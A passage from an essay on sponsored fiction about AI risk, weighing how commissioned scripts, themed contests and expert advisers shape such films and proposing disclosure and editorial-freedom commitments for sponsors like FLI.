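These objections apply least to advice that a writer requests, because the writer has already chosen the subject and can ignore the expert. Alex Garland used the freedom Le Guin wanted for writers when he kept Ava's private smile in *Ex Machina* against his adviser's wishes. The main risk is secrecy, since advisers often sign nondisclosure agreements.

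A commissioned script is the most open to both political and artistic objections, because the sponsor chooses the conclusion and can reject a draft that departs from it. Viewers are less likely to be misled, though, if the film looks like a campaign film and names its sponsor. A themed prize gives the writer more freedom but can mislead more easily, because the winning work appears to be one artist's independent view. The audience doesn't see the entries that reached a different conclusion or learn about the writers who read the brief and chose not to enter.

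### What a sponsor could promise

A sponsor that took the objections seriously would start by adding the credit described above, stating who paid, what they asked for, whether they could change the script, and where the money originally came from. If viewers absorbed in a film argue with it less, a notice beforehand might weaken its effect, so a reasonable compromise would be to put the notice in the end credits and the video's description. If even this spoils the film, the sponsor should worry that the film relied on viewers not knowing who was behind it.

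The sponsor's second promise would be to give up approval of the script. Experts could still correct mistakes, and the writer could ignore them, as television writers can. The sponsor would also have to pay in full however the story ends, because a writer who might lose the last installment will write what they guess the sponsor wants. A group that needs control, as FLI did for *Slaughterbots*, can keep it and call the result a campaign film.

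Sponsors would find it hardest to let writers reach the opposite conclusion from their own. FLI's 2024 contest could have asked what would happen to humanity if people built superintelligence, rather than how superintelligence might threaten humanity, and could have given less weight to conveying the risks. The hopeful contests need the same change, since FLI's worldbuilders had to avoid dystopia and Stanford's writers could not present AI as a threat. Outside judges would also help, and Kayser-Bril would be a good choice.

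Donors who fund stories that play down the risk of extinction would learn which objections audiences find most persuasive, though those who expect extinction may find the idea perverse. A frightening winner would also be more credible if a reassuring story could have beaten it. Shepherd says she could make an equally good film in which AI risk doesn't matter. FLI could start by commissioning that film and showing the two together.
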